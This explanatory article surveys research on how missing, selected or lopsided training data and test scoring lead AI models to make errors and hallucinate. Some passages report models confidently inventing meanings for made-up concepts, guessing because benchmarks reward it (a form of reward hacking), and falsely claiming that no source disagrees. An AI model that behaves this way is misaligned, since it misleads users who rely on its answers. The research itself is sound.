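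The last column helps to explain where the remaining knowledge came from. It covers facts the models got wrong in English, so they are unlikely to have carried the right answers over to Persian. The model trained without any Persian sentence that mentioned both Einstein and Princeton scored 30.1% on these facts, the same as the model missing only unrelated text. Oji and colleagues conclude that the facts were still present in the Persian text in some form. When they removed every sentence naming the subject, the score fell to 24.4%, almost the same as the English-only model. But the difference between 30.1% and 24.4% is only about a dozen correct answers, so the scores for all 500 facts are stronger evidence.

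Oji and colleagues suspect that the model combined neighbouring sentences. A text might say "Einstein spent his last years in New Jersey. He died in Princeton." Neither sentence contains both "Einstein" and "Princeton", so both would remain in the corpus. This can't explain the OLMo 2 results, because Nadkarni and colleagues replaced every document that contained both names. However, OLMo 2 had already trained on text that might have contained the fact, whereas the Persian experiment edited all the Persian text its model ever saw. In both cases, removing the obvious statements of a fact left much of the knowledge in place, and removing every mention of the subject had a far larger effect.

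These experiments show that missing text can cause a model not to know something. They are weaker evidence about hallucination, because the models always had to choose one of the answers provided, while a chatbot could also say "I don't know".

### What does the model put in the gap?

When a model's training data lacks a fact, its wrong answers usually follow patterns in the rest of the data. Oji and colleagues saw this when they changed the wrong options in their test. In the harder version, the wrong options for an Iranian poet's birthplace might all be Iranian cities. In the easier version, the researchers picked them at random from the answers to other birthplace questions. The model that had never seen the subjects in Persian got 32.4% right in the harder version and 42.4% in the easier one.

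The model could often predict from a Persian name that someone came from Iran, but the name didn't help it choose between Iranian cities. If a chatbot answers in the same way, its mistake will look plausible to anyone who knows roughly who the poet was. This is one reason users find it hard to notice errors caused by missing data.

Training text that names a subject without giving useful facts about it can even lower accuracy. In another version of the Persian text, Oji and colleagues replaced the sentences about their subjects with neutral ones that kept the names but left out the relevant facts. Accuracy was 28.0%, down from 32.4% when the model never saw the names in Persian. The researchers suggest that the neutral sentences may have given the model a shallow idea of each subject that weakened what it had learned in English. The repetitive wording may instead have harmed the model in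 general. They didn't test which explanation is right.

Nadkarni and colleagues changed a pattern directly in an experiment on gender bias. They asked OLMo 2 which person "she" referred to in sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design." The right answer shouldn't depend on whether the pronoun is "he" or "she". They chose pairs of sentences that the model got right when the pronoun matched the stereotype for the profession and wrong when it didn't.

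They then found documents that mentioned these professions and reversed the stereotyped pronouns, so that "he" became "she" in documents about professions with mostly male workers. The edits affected no more than 0.7% of the tokens. After retraining, the bias was smaller in both versions of OLMo 2, for professions with male and female stereotypes alike. Each of these four conditions had only 18 to 91 pairs of test sentences, but the bias shrank in all of them. The edits changed how often particular pronouns appeared in the same documents as particular professions, without adding or removing any facts about developers, and this was enough to change the model's answers.

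### Facts that a model knows in only one language

A fact can be well covered in one language and rare in another. People who use a chatbot in a language with little text online therefore depend on the model carrying over what it learned from other languages. Oji and colleagues had plenty of Persian text in their experiment, but they created a similar gap for 500 facts by removing every Persian sentence about the subjects of those facts.

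The model could then correctly answer in Persian 39.9% of the facts it got right in English, compared with 27.5% for the English-only model. Some knowledge carried over, but the model still failed on most of the facts it knew in English when asked in Persian.

Accuracy in Persian depended heavily on how often a subject appeared in the English text. For subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions, it was close to that of the English-only model, even for facts that the model got right in English. For subjects with 100,000 to 10 million mentions, it was 46% to 51%. Even for the most familiar subjects, those with 1 million to 10 million mentions, accuracy was below the 82% reached by the model trained on the complete Persian text.

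This puts facts about Persian culture at a particular disadvantage. The typical internationally known subject in the test appeared about 196,000 times in the English text, but the typical subject with Persian roots appeared only 284 times. In English, the model got 60.6% of the facts about the first group right and 21.1% of the facts about the second, which is about as good as guessing. That left only about 24 facts about the second group on which to measure how well its knowledge carried over into Persian, and it got about six of them right in Persian.

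The evidence about frequency is weaker than the evidence from removing sentences, because Oji and colleagues controlled what the model read in Persian but didn't change how often anyone appeared in English. Famous people may also be easier to learn about for other reasons, for example because texts about them agree more closely.

A larger model might also do better. Oji and colleagues cite Goldman and colleagues, who found that larger models recall more facts overall but are not much better at carrying them from one language to another. Goldman's team compared already trained models and did not remove anything from the training data. These results don't establish how a current commercial model would perform in Persian, let alone in a language with far less text.

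### Can word counts predict a model's mistakes?

If missing text causes errors, searching the training corpus might help predict them. Kandpal et al. (2023) and Mallen et al. (2023) reported that language models do worse on rare subjects. Zhang, Gotti et al. (2025) tried to turn this into a practical test for errors in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*. They built a searchable index of RedPajama, a corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens, and questioned two models trained on it. They then counted how often phrases and short token sequences from each question and answer appeared in the corpus.

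How often a question's wording appeared in the training data was only weakly related to whether the models answered it correctly. On general knowledge questions that the models had to answer from memory, in a random pair of one correctly and one wrongly answered question, the correctly answered one had the more common wording about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The probability that the model gave to its answer predicted mistakes better.

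This doesn't contradict the experiments with edited text, because counting words is a crude way to measure coverage. One of the researchers' example questions is which two authors wrote the *Communist Manifesto*, published on 21 February 1848. The word "Manifesto" appears about 1.6 million times in the part of RedPajama that they searched, and the sequence "21, 1848" about 4,600 times. Neither count measures how many texts name Marx and Engels as the authors. Many of the uses of "Manifesto" may refer to other manifestos, and a text that answers the question may use different words.

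Answers whose wording appeared very often in the corpus were also frequently wrong, and Zhang and colleagues think the models were repeating memorised or formulaic phrases. In the main results, any answer that didn't exactly match a reference answer counted as a hallucination, so some "hallucinations" may have been right but differently worded.

The counts were more useful when combined with the model's own probabilities. On a set of trivia questions, a simple classifier that used only the probabilities told right answers from wrong ones 77.3% of the time. Adding the counts raised this to 78.1%. On NQ-Open, a set of questions from a different source, adding the counts raised accuracy from 58.8% to 72.7%. But a plain cut-off on the model's probability already reached 64.2% on NQ-Open, and the results there varied a lot between runs.

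Even a strong relationship would not have shown that low word counts cause errors. Questions with unusual wording may be harder for a model to understand, whatever the corpus contains about the answer. Word counts can help identify answers that need checking, but they aren't enough to explain why a particular answer was wrong.

### Invented concepts and rare ones

Researchers don't need to count how often a concept appears in training data if the concept doesn't exist. For *PHANTOMBENCH*, a test of whether models indicate when they lack knowledge, Jung and Gonen (2026) made up more than 60,000 concepts by recombining parts of real names and technical terms. Examples include "entermolecule chemistry", "Polish Amarante municipal election" and a supposed conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human". They kept only concepts with no exact match in a corpus of more than 2.3 trillion tokens.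 They then asked 21 models whether the concepts exist, what they mean, and when or where they originated. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it treated the concept as real.

They also compared the invented concepts with real ones, which they classed as rare if they appeared at most 15 times in the corpus and common if they appeared at least 500 times. They measured how often eight models declined to answer different types of question about each of the three groups. Models that often declined a type of question about invented concepts also tended to decline it often about rare ones, with a correlation of 0.755. The correlation between invented and common concepts was only 0.322.

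Jung and Gonen conclude that researchers can use invented concepts in place of rare ones to study how models handle unfamiliar subjects. This is useful because checking thousands of answers about obscure medical terms is hard, whereas any description of "entermolecule chemistry" is certain to be made up. But a correlation of 0.755 doesn't mean that the rates are the same. A model may also answer correctly about a rare concept, so the hallucination rate for invented concepts can't serve as an error rate for rare ones.

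The comparison is also only an association. Jung and Gonen didn't make any concept rarer, and they took their counts from a corpus that is known to be the training data of only one of the eight models. For the other seven, the counts are a rough guide to how common a concept is in text generally. A word coined after 2023 might not be in the corpus, so the test could count it as invented. The word would be much like an invented one to a model whose training data end before then, but a more recent model might know it and answer correctly, which the test would count as a hallucination.

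None of the models was reliable, but their hallucination rates differed widely. On the full test, Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B hallucinated in 7.3% of cases and Google's Gemma 3 12B in 73.3%. Neither model can have learned what an invented concept means, so how well their data covered it can't explain the difference. A gap in the data leaves a model without the right answer, but something else determines whether it makes one up.

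The wording of the question also mattered. Six widely used open models had an average hallucination rate of 16.2% when asked whether a concept exists, and 33.4% when asked what it means. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a commercial model from Google, accepted invented technical terms as real in only 2.8% of cases when asked whether they existed. It gave a meaning in 35.0% of cases when the question assumed the terms existed and asked what they meant.

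Larger models weren't always better. In the Qwen 3 family, the rates mostly fell as the models grew to 14 billion parameters, then rose again at 32 billion. Extra training data from a specialist field also had mixed results. A medical version of Gemma 3 hallucinated about invented medical terms in 47.2% of cases, compared with 90.1% for the general version. But a medical version of Mistral 7B did worse than the original, at 76.0% compared with 66.8%, and a legal version did much worse on invented legal terms.

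A low hallucination rate can also be misleading. Llama 3.1 8B declined relatively often to answer questions about real concepts too, so its low rate may partly reflect a general reluctance to answer. A model that correctly says it doesn't recognise a term may also go on to make false claims about related subjects. Jung and Gonen found false information in 17.2% of a sample of 64 replies in which the model had declined to answer.

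The commercial models in the test, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, date from 2025, so these rates may not apply to newer ones. The test also measures how models answer without web search. Jung and Gonen noticed that chatbots with web search often decline to answer questions about invented concepts, probably because the search finds nothing. They expect search to be less reliable for rare terms, which may return a few unhelpful results, and for languages other than English. Hospitals and other organisations that handle sensitive information may not be able to let a model search the web.

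## How can accurate but selected or one-sided data mislead?

A model can learn a false rule from records that are all correct. Here is an example with invented numbers. Without treatment, pneumonia kills 20% of patients who have asthma and 10% of those who don't. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals give every asthma patient intensive care, and only 5% of them die. The other patients get no special treatment, and 10% of them die.

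The records list 50 deaths among 1,000 asthma patients and 100 among 1,000 other patients. A model trained on these records to predict deaths will rate the asthma patients' risk as half that of the others. If a hospital then uses the model to decide who can safely go home, the asthma patients will be among the first to leave, and 200 of them will die instead of 50.

More records of the same kind wouldn't help the hospital, just as they wouldn't help the bank that has records only of the loans it granted. The hospital needs to know how many asthma patients would die without intensive care, but every asthma patient in the records received it.

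### The real asthma case

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the case behind this example. In the mid-1990s, a large American project compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one set of patients, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

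Another method in the project was less accurate but produced rules that people could read. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was a true pattern in the data. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which according to Caruana and colleagues lowered their risk below that of the general population.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same rule. They could have corrected it, for example by retraining the networks without the asthma patients, but they couldn't read the networks to find what else needed correcting. If pregnant women had also received more intensive treatment, for instance, a network might have recommended sending them home. They chose logistic regression instead because, although that model had also learned the asthma rule, they could correct it by changing a single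 number.

Caruana and colleagues later tried a newer kind of readable model on the records of 14,199 patients from the project. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They suspected that these patients also received earlier and more aggressive care, but hadn't confirmed it. An expert can remove such a pattern from the model or reverse it, but reversing it requires a figure from medical knowledge, because the records don't show how dangerous pneumonia is for asthma patients who stay at home.

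Whether the model is wrong depends on what people use it for. In the slides *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the original model good for health insurers. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die given the care they normally receive, and with that care, asthma does go with a lower risk.

### Why the reason for a gap matters

The pneumonia records were also missing some test results. If nobody had measured a patient's blood urea nitrogen, which can indicate kidney damage, the database listed the value as 0. The model learned to associate these zeros with lower risk, presumably because doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy.

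Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst can safely ignore the process that made data go missing. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, an introduction to the subject, explains the resulting categories with a weighing scale:

- **Missing completely at random:** every measurement has the same chance of being missing, for example because the scale's batteries ran out.
- **Missing at random:** the chance is the same within groups that the data identify. The scale fails more often on soft surfaces, but someone has recorded the surface each time.
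- **Missing not at random:** the chance still varies for reasons the data don't contain. The scale may fail more often with heavy objects, so their weights are missing because they are heavy.

Despite its name, data "missing at random" can be missing very unevenly, as long as the recorded information accounts for the unevenness. Rubin showed that analysts using likelihood-based or Bayesian methods can then safely ignore how the gaps arose, provided that the parameters of the missing-data process are distinct from the ones being estimated.

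Suppose 100 people with the same income apply to a bank for a loan (these numbers are also invented). Fifty of them each have a 90% chance of repaying and the other fifty each have a 50% chance, so about 70 of the 100 would repay. If the bank lends to a random half of them, about 70% of its borrowers will repay, which is the right figure for the whole group. Even if the bank lends to a larger share of people with higher incomes, a model can still get the right figure for each income group by treating the groups separately.

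Now suppose that a loan officer interviews all 100 applicants, lends to the fifty more reliable ones and doesn't write down her impressions. About 45 of the fifty repay. A model trained on those loans with income as its only input will predict a 90% repayment rate for all 100 applicants, although half of the rejected ones would have defaulted. The officer's decisions depended on her impressions, which predict repayment but aren't in the data, so the outcomes are missing not at random.

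The bank can't detect the problem from its repayment figures, because the rate could also be 90% if all the applicants were equally reliable. It has to find out how the officer chose among them. If it can't, it can test different assumptions about the rejected applicants. If 50% of them would repay, the rate for all 100 applicants is 70%, and if 80% would repay, it is 85%.

### When someone's decision hides the outcome

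*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju and colleagues, gave a name to cases in which people learn an outcome only if someone makes a particular decision. Its main example is bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant would miss the next hearing only if the judge releases them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that the outcomes missing for detained defendants are the ones that courts' risk-assessment tools are supposed to predict.

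This makes such tools hard to test as well as to train. A developer who tests the model on a held-out group of released defendants will find that it does well on people like those judges already release. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the evaluation data come from the same decision system the developer hopes to improve.

Lakkaraju and colleagues avoid part of the problem by using differences between judges. Suppose one judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a stricter judge releases 80 of 100. The researchers start with the 90, whose outcomes are on record, and let the model pick ten more to detain. They then compare how many of the remaining 80 missed a hearing with how many of the stricter judge's 80 did. This comparison is fair only if both judges see similar defendants. It also leaves out the ten people whom the lenient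 judge detained.

The gap can persist once a model makes the decisions. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies a setting in which the current model scores each applicant and the decision-maker sees outcomes only for those who score above a threshold. If a bank's model wrongly gives taxi drivers scores below the threshold, the bank lends to none of them. Its next records then contain no taxi drivers who repaid, so retraining can't correct the mistake.

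### How selection can reverse a prediction

*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) shows how selection can not only make a model less accurate but also make it rank patients in the wrong order. The paper studies models that look for heart disease in an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Some kinds of heart disease change the recording, while others, such as unstable angina, may leave it normal. Confirming the disease requires an invasive test, which doctors give to only some patients.

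A patient with a very abnormal ECG will probably get the test anyway. A patient with a normal ECG usually gets it because the doctor is worried about something else that isn't in the model's data, such as chest pain or a blood result. Patients tested despite a normal ECG are therefore much more likely to be ill than other people with a normal ECG.

The researchers' simulation illustrates how strong this effect can be. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease that doesn't affect the ECG. Under the most selective testing policy, among 1,000 patients with the most normal ECG, doctors test about 82 of the 100 who have the disease and 122 of the 900 who don't. So 40% of the tested patients have it, compared with 2% of the untested ones. When the ECG is at its most abnormal, doctors test 90% of patients whether or not they have the disease, so 10% of each group has it.

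The simulation also includes disease that does show on the ECG. The total risk is then as follows:

| | Most normal ECG | Most abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Tested patients | 43.1% | 41.5% |
| Untested patients | 7.2% | 41.5% |

A model that learned the risks of the tested patients perfectly would still rate the most normal ECG as slightly more dangerous than the most abnormal one. That ranking is badly wrong for untested patients.

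Schubert and colleagues found a similar reversal with real patients. They trained three ECG models to predict which emergency patients would receive a stent or bypass surgery within ten days, using only patients who had undergone the invasive test. Among tested patients, the models had AUCs of 0.740 to 0.770. They then applied the models to 65,854 emergency visits by untested patients and checked who had a major cardiovascular event within 30 days. The AUCs for these visits were 0.381 to 0.478, which is worse than chance.

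These figures don't measure the effect of selection alone, because the outcome also changed from treatment to later events, some of which had nothing to do with missed heart disease. A second experiment gives better evidence. The researchers used records from a hospital in Chongqing to train separate models for different kinds of heart disease, then applied them all to the same untested patients. A model for heart attacks caused by a blocked artery, which tend to show on an ECG, had an AUC of 0.709, while a model for unstable angina had an AUC of 0.310. Among the 10% of patients with the highest angina scores, 5.7% had a major event, compared with 34.3% of the 10% with the lowest.

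One result fits less neatly. A model for another type of heart attack, which can also occur with a normal ECG, still reached 0.680.

A common remedy is to give more weight to tested patients who resemble the untested ones. In a simulation, this didn't prevent the reversal when the weights depended only on the ECG. It worked when the weights used the true probability of being tested, but that probability depended on clinical information the model didn't have.

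### Groups that appear rarely in the data

A model can also do badly on a group that makes up only a small part of the data. Suppose a developer tests a skin-cancer model on 1,000 images of melanoma, 960 on light skin and 40 on dark skin. If the model misses 5% of the cancers on light skin and 40% of those on dark skin, it misses 48 and 16 respectively, or 64 in total. The developer can truthfully advertise that the model finds 93.6% of melanomas, but a patient with dark skin who relies on that figure will be misled.

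Training can produce this gap without anyone intending it. Suppose the training set also has 960 images of light skin and 40 of dark skin. Getting another 1% of the light-skin images right corrects about ten errors, while getting another 20% of the dark-skin images right corrects only eight. Training to reduce total errors therefore favours the first improvement.

Patel Housley, Samia and Motaparthi (2025), in *Performance Evaluation of ChatGPT-4o in Dermatological Diagnoses Across Fitzpatrick Skin Types*, looked for such a gap in a chatbot that patients could use for free. They collected 324 images of skin conditions with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses and grouped them by Fitzpatrick skin type, a scale from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). For each image, ChatGPT-4o gave three possible diagnoses and judged whether the condition was malignant. For melanoma, the model was significantly less accurate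 on types III to VI than on types I and II. It missed more of the melanomas and raised more false alarms.

ChatGPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may do better, but the gap isn't unique to it. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a 2025 review that pooled results from many studies, found that the AUC was 0.07 lower for darker skin (for example, 0.83 instead of 0.90). The review attributes the gap largely to a shortage of training images of dark skin. Chest X-ray models also miss disease more often in some groups, according to repeated findings described in *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, and the differences can be larger for combinations such as Black female patients.

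A shortage of images plausibly causes much of the gap in dermatology, but these comparisons can't prove it. *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* describes a 2021 study by Aggarwal that used two sets of 150 skin-cancer images, one for lighter skin (types I to III) and the other for darker skin (types IV to VI). The models trained on lighter skin were still better at telling melanoma from another common skin cancer, and the number of images can't explain that difference. The images of darker skin may have been of lower quality, or the cancers in them may have been harder to tell apart.

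*Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* makes a similar point about research on magnified images of the skin. Studies measure skin tone inconsistently, and the effects of pigmentation are hard to separate from those of the type of lesion, its place on the body and how the picture was taken. Changing the mix of training images and retraining the model, as Nadkarni and colleagues did with gendered pronouns in text, would provide stronger evidence.

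### When a model gives one side of a disputed fact

Sources often disagree about a fact, and a language model may have seen one version far more often than the other. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, tested whether models mention both versions. They searched web documents for conflicting statements about the same fact, such as Mother Teresa's date of birth (26 or 27 August 1910). They kept only the 1,094 questions that had independent sources for each answer and that human reviewers approved.

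The researchers then put these questions to 32 models without web search. They told the models to state all the values they could recall if reputable sources disagreed, so incomplete answers weren't just attempts to be brief. Kimi K3 did best, giving both accounts for 52.4% of the questions and only one for 45.3%. For the remaining 2.4%, it gave neither or added a wrong answer. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did almost as well.

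Models may give one-sided answers because most of the texts they learn from give only one version. When biographies disagree about a date of birth, each usually gives one date without mentioning the other, so few texts contain both dates even if the corpus does. A model that continues text in the usual way will then give one date, most often the more common one. The model learns from the same lopsided text whether a version is rare because few people wrote about it or because someone deliberately removed it.

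Pan and colleagues looked for this effect by counting the documents that supported each account. Models gave more complete answers to questions whose rarer account had more support. An increase of one standard deviation in that support (on a logarithmic scale) was associated with a rise of 15 percentage points in the share of models that gave both accounts. When the more common account had more support, there were fewer failures but also more answers that gave only one account. Most developers don't publish their training data, so the researchers counted documents in a public corpus. They caution that the results are associations and that the counts don't measure what any particular model was trained on.

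Giving only one account isn't always misleading. Some sources reported 78 votes in favour in a New Zealand parliamentary vote and others reported 80, a difference Pan and colleagues attribute to a corrected tally. A model that gives only the corrected number has told the user what they need to know. Most of the questions in their study are about dates, numbers and similar details, so the results may not apply to political or moral disputes.

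In other cases, leaving something out changes what the reader believes. In 2013, one website reported that an Italian court had sentenced the fashion designers Domenico Dolce and Stefano Gabbana to 20 months in jail for tax evasion. Another reported a sentence of the same length but said it was suspended. A chatbot that leaves out the word "suspended" may not say anything false, but the reader will probably conclude that the two men had to go to prison. None of the 32 models gave both accounts. Even an answer with both would mislead someone who wanted to know how the case ended, because Italy's highest court cleared the designers in 2014.

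Larger models gave complete answers more often, but they also gave one-sided answers more often. In the Qwen 3.5 family, the smallest model failed on 81.4% of the questions and the largest on 8.5%. The share of answers with both accounts rose from 1.7% to 32.3%, while the share with only one rose from 17.0% to 59.2%. The largest model gave correct but incomplete answers to many of the questions the smallest had failed. A user who checks such an answer against a single source may well find that it matches.

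A model can give a one-sided answer even when it has learned the other side. Pan and colleagues asked a small Qwen model when Marilyn Monroe died. When it answered directly, it gave 5 August 1962 as the usual date and added that some biographies suggest 4 August. When it worked through the question before answering, it gave only 5 August and claimed that no reputable source reports a different date.

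## Why does a model answer when it could admit the gap?

Jung and Gonen's test with invented concepts showed that a gap in the training data doesn't determine whether a model guesses or says "I don't know". Researchers have proposed three reasons why models guess: most tests give no credit for abstaining, fine-tuning often includes facts that the model didn't learn in pretraining, and a model's internal signals of ignorance may be wrong or too weak to stop an answer.

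### How scoring rewards a guess

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 40% chance of being right earns 0.4 points on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of scoring, whatever the test-taker believes. At least one possible answer must have some chance of being right, so giving that answer has an expected score above 0.

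Now suppose that a wrong answer costs L points, while abstaining still scores 0. If p is the probability that the guess is right, its expected score is

p − L × (1 − p)

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining earns 0, a guess with probability p of being right has a positive expected score only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). This threshold is 50% when L = 1, 75% when L = 3 and 90% when L = 9. At 40% confidence, a guess has an expected score of −0.2 points when L = 1 and −1.4 when L = 3, so abstaining scores better on average in both cases.

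A test can create the same incentive by giving partial credit for "I don't know". If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.75, guessing again raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above 75%. Exams for people have long used such rules. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score" that subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so L = 1.

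No single penalty for wrong answers suits every question. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. In the published guidelines for its models, OpenAI ranks a right answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last, but doesn't say how much better each is than the next.

### What the popular tests reward

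In June 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests used in four well-known public rankings of AI models. Nine gave practically no credit for "I don't know". Some were multiple-choice exams without that option, and SWE-bench, a set of software problems, scored an admission of uncertainty the same as an incorrect fix.

The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real users on a scale from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, and a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

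Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, also reports how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. This calibration score doesn't measure hallucination, because a model can get a perfect score by answering every question wrongly and stating 0% confidence each time. Some users will ignore that warning and believe the answers.

Other tests do reward abstention. One includes a question about who probably planted a bomb after witnesses saw a Christian and a Muslim running from the scene, and the right answer is that nobody can tell. Kalai and colleagues argue that such tests have little influence as long as the headline scores reward guessing. Developers use those scores to choose between training data, methods and finished models, so a change that prevents many errors but loses a few right answers appears to make the model worse.

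On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. Its GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made nearly four times as many errors. If a correct answer earned one point and an error lost one, GPT-5-mini would average about −0.05 points per question and o4-mini about −0.56.

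The researchers then added a sentence to each question saying that only right answers would count and that the model should make its best guess. GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, but its error rate rose to 76.7%. Only about one in ten of the extra answers was right, so GPT-5-mini had mostly been right to abstain.

### Telling the model how errors count

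Kalai and colleagues use the term "open rubric" for a question that comes with its scoring rule. A student who knows that wrong answers lose marks will guess less, and a model that is given the rule can do the same. Usually the rubric is closed, so the model can't know how much a wrong answer will lower its score.

They tested the idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 in February 2026, using the same 4,326 questions. They also tried a simple way to reduce hallucinations, in which each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. This works because invented details often change from one attempt to the next, as Kalai's three birthdays did.

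| Model | Correct, closed rubric | Wrong, closed rubric | Score with open rubric, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

(The first figure in each cell is without the consistency check and the second is with it. The error rates follow from the published scores and are approximate.)

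For GPT-5, the check removed about two thirds of the errors but lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points. A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models. With a one-point penalty stated in the question, the check improves every model's score.

It also improved the scores slightly when the open rubric stated no penalty, for example from 0.71 to 0.73 for Gemini 3 Pro. With no penalty for errors, there is no reason to abstain, so the model instead picked the better of its two answers. The gain therefore came from having a second attempt and doesn't show that abstaining can raise accuracy.

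Without the check, all four models scored below zero at L = 3 and L = 9, so each would have done better by replying "I don't know" to every question. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of a model's attempted answers were right at L = 3, and fewer than 90% at L = 9. With one exception, the models abstained more as the stated stakes rose, but not nearly enough. Stating the rule helps, but these models were still too confident to follow it well.

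The experiment used default settings and wasn't designed to rank the four models, all of which now have successors. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that closed rubrics have the advantage of resembling ordinary use. People who ask a chatbot about a medicine rarely specify a penalty for wrong answers.

### Does the model have a choice?

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects this explanation. According to the paper, a model "does not choose between answering and not answering". It only generates text, so what OpenAI calls guessing is all it can do, and changing the rewards can't alter that.

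A language model can answer "I don't know" even though, as the paper correctly says, it always generates text. GPT-5-mini abstained on most of the SimpleQA questions and almost stopped doing so when the instructions changed. For the incentive account to work, it is enough that training makes high-scoring replies more likely and that developers keep the models with the best scores. The model doesn't need to weigh its options as a student does.

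A model may invent an answer because it lacks the fact or because training rewarded it for answering instead of abstaining. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both causes but don't separate them in an experiment. The paper proposes comparing requests about obscure but real things with requests that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to answer either kind, so a difference in its behaviour would be hard to explain by ability alone.

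The four-model experiment shows that common scoring rules favour models that guess, but it doesn't separate the two causes, because Kalai and colleagues changed the instructions and the scoring, not the training. They didn't measure how many fewer hallucinations a chatbot would produce if its developers used other tests. Three of the four researchers work or worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in whether people see hallucination as a fault in the models or in the tests.

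### Fine-tuning on facts the model never learned

Suppose a company pays people to write example answers that train its chatbot to discuss local politics. One of them looks up a councillor's birthday and includes it in an answer. If the model never learned that date in pretraining, the example may teach it the date, but it may also teach it a more general habit of giving a date whenever someone asks for one, whether or not it knows the answer.

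Kang and colleagues (2024) found that a fine-tuned model responds to unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers paired with unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data. If those answers state dates confidently, the model will tend to do the same. Gekhman and colleagues (2024) found that a model's tendency to hallucinate grew with the share of new knowledge in its fine-tuning data. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) traces this line of research to several earlier studies, including these two.

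This is hard to study with real facts because nobody can be sure which ones a model has already seen. Dang and colleagues therefore invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a degree subject and a university. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on the biographies of 2,000 of them and withheld the other 1,000. Then they fine-tuned the model to answer questions. In the baseline version, all the questions were about people whose biographies the model had seen. In four other versions, the questions about one attribute, such as birth years, were about the withheld people instead.

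The test questions were about people who appeared in the biographies but not in fine-tuning.

| Attribute with unfamiliar facts | Accuracy on that attribute, baseline | Accuracy after unfamiliar facts | Accuracy on real-world questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | – | – | 19.9% |
| Birth year | 54.9% | 25.2% | 17.9% |
| Death year | 65.0% | 32.2% | 16.8% |
| Degree subject | 51.9% | 24.4% | 16.5% |
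| University | 44.2% | 17.9% | 14.3% |

Fine-tuning on unfamiliar birth years more than halved the model's accuracy on birth years it had seen in the biographies. Accuracy fell much less on the other three attributes, for which the training questions were still about familiar people. On death years, for example, it fell from 65.0% to 61.8%. Accuracy also fell on a separate test of real-world facts unrelated to the invented people.

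Accuracy also depended on the mix of familiar and unfamiliar questions. The researchers replaced between 5% and 100% of the questions about one attribute with unfamiliar ones. When they kept the remaining familiar questions, accuracy fell slowly at first and sharply only once unfamiliar facts dominated. When they removed those questions, even a few unfamiliar facts severely reduced accuracy. A developer who checks only the overall share of new facts could therefore miss a small group of questions in which every fact is new.

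### Why new facts disturb old ones

Dang and colleagues measured the model's attention to the person's name when it began its answer. The more unfamiliar facts the fine-tuning data contained, the weaker this attention was and the more errors the model made. This fits the experiment by Zucchet and colleagues, in which a model began to recall facts about individuals only after it had learned to attend to their names. A model that makes little use of the name has to base its answer on the rest of the question, which is the same for everyone.

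To test whether the loss of attention causes the errors, the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with an extra penalty for changes in the model's attention. Accuracy then fell much less, both on the attribute with unfamiliar facts and on the real-world questions. The results weren't fully consistent, since for some groups of questions attention to names dropped further with the penalty than without it. Dang and colleagues say this is because the penalty also prevents the increase in attention that familiar facts would normally produce.

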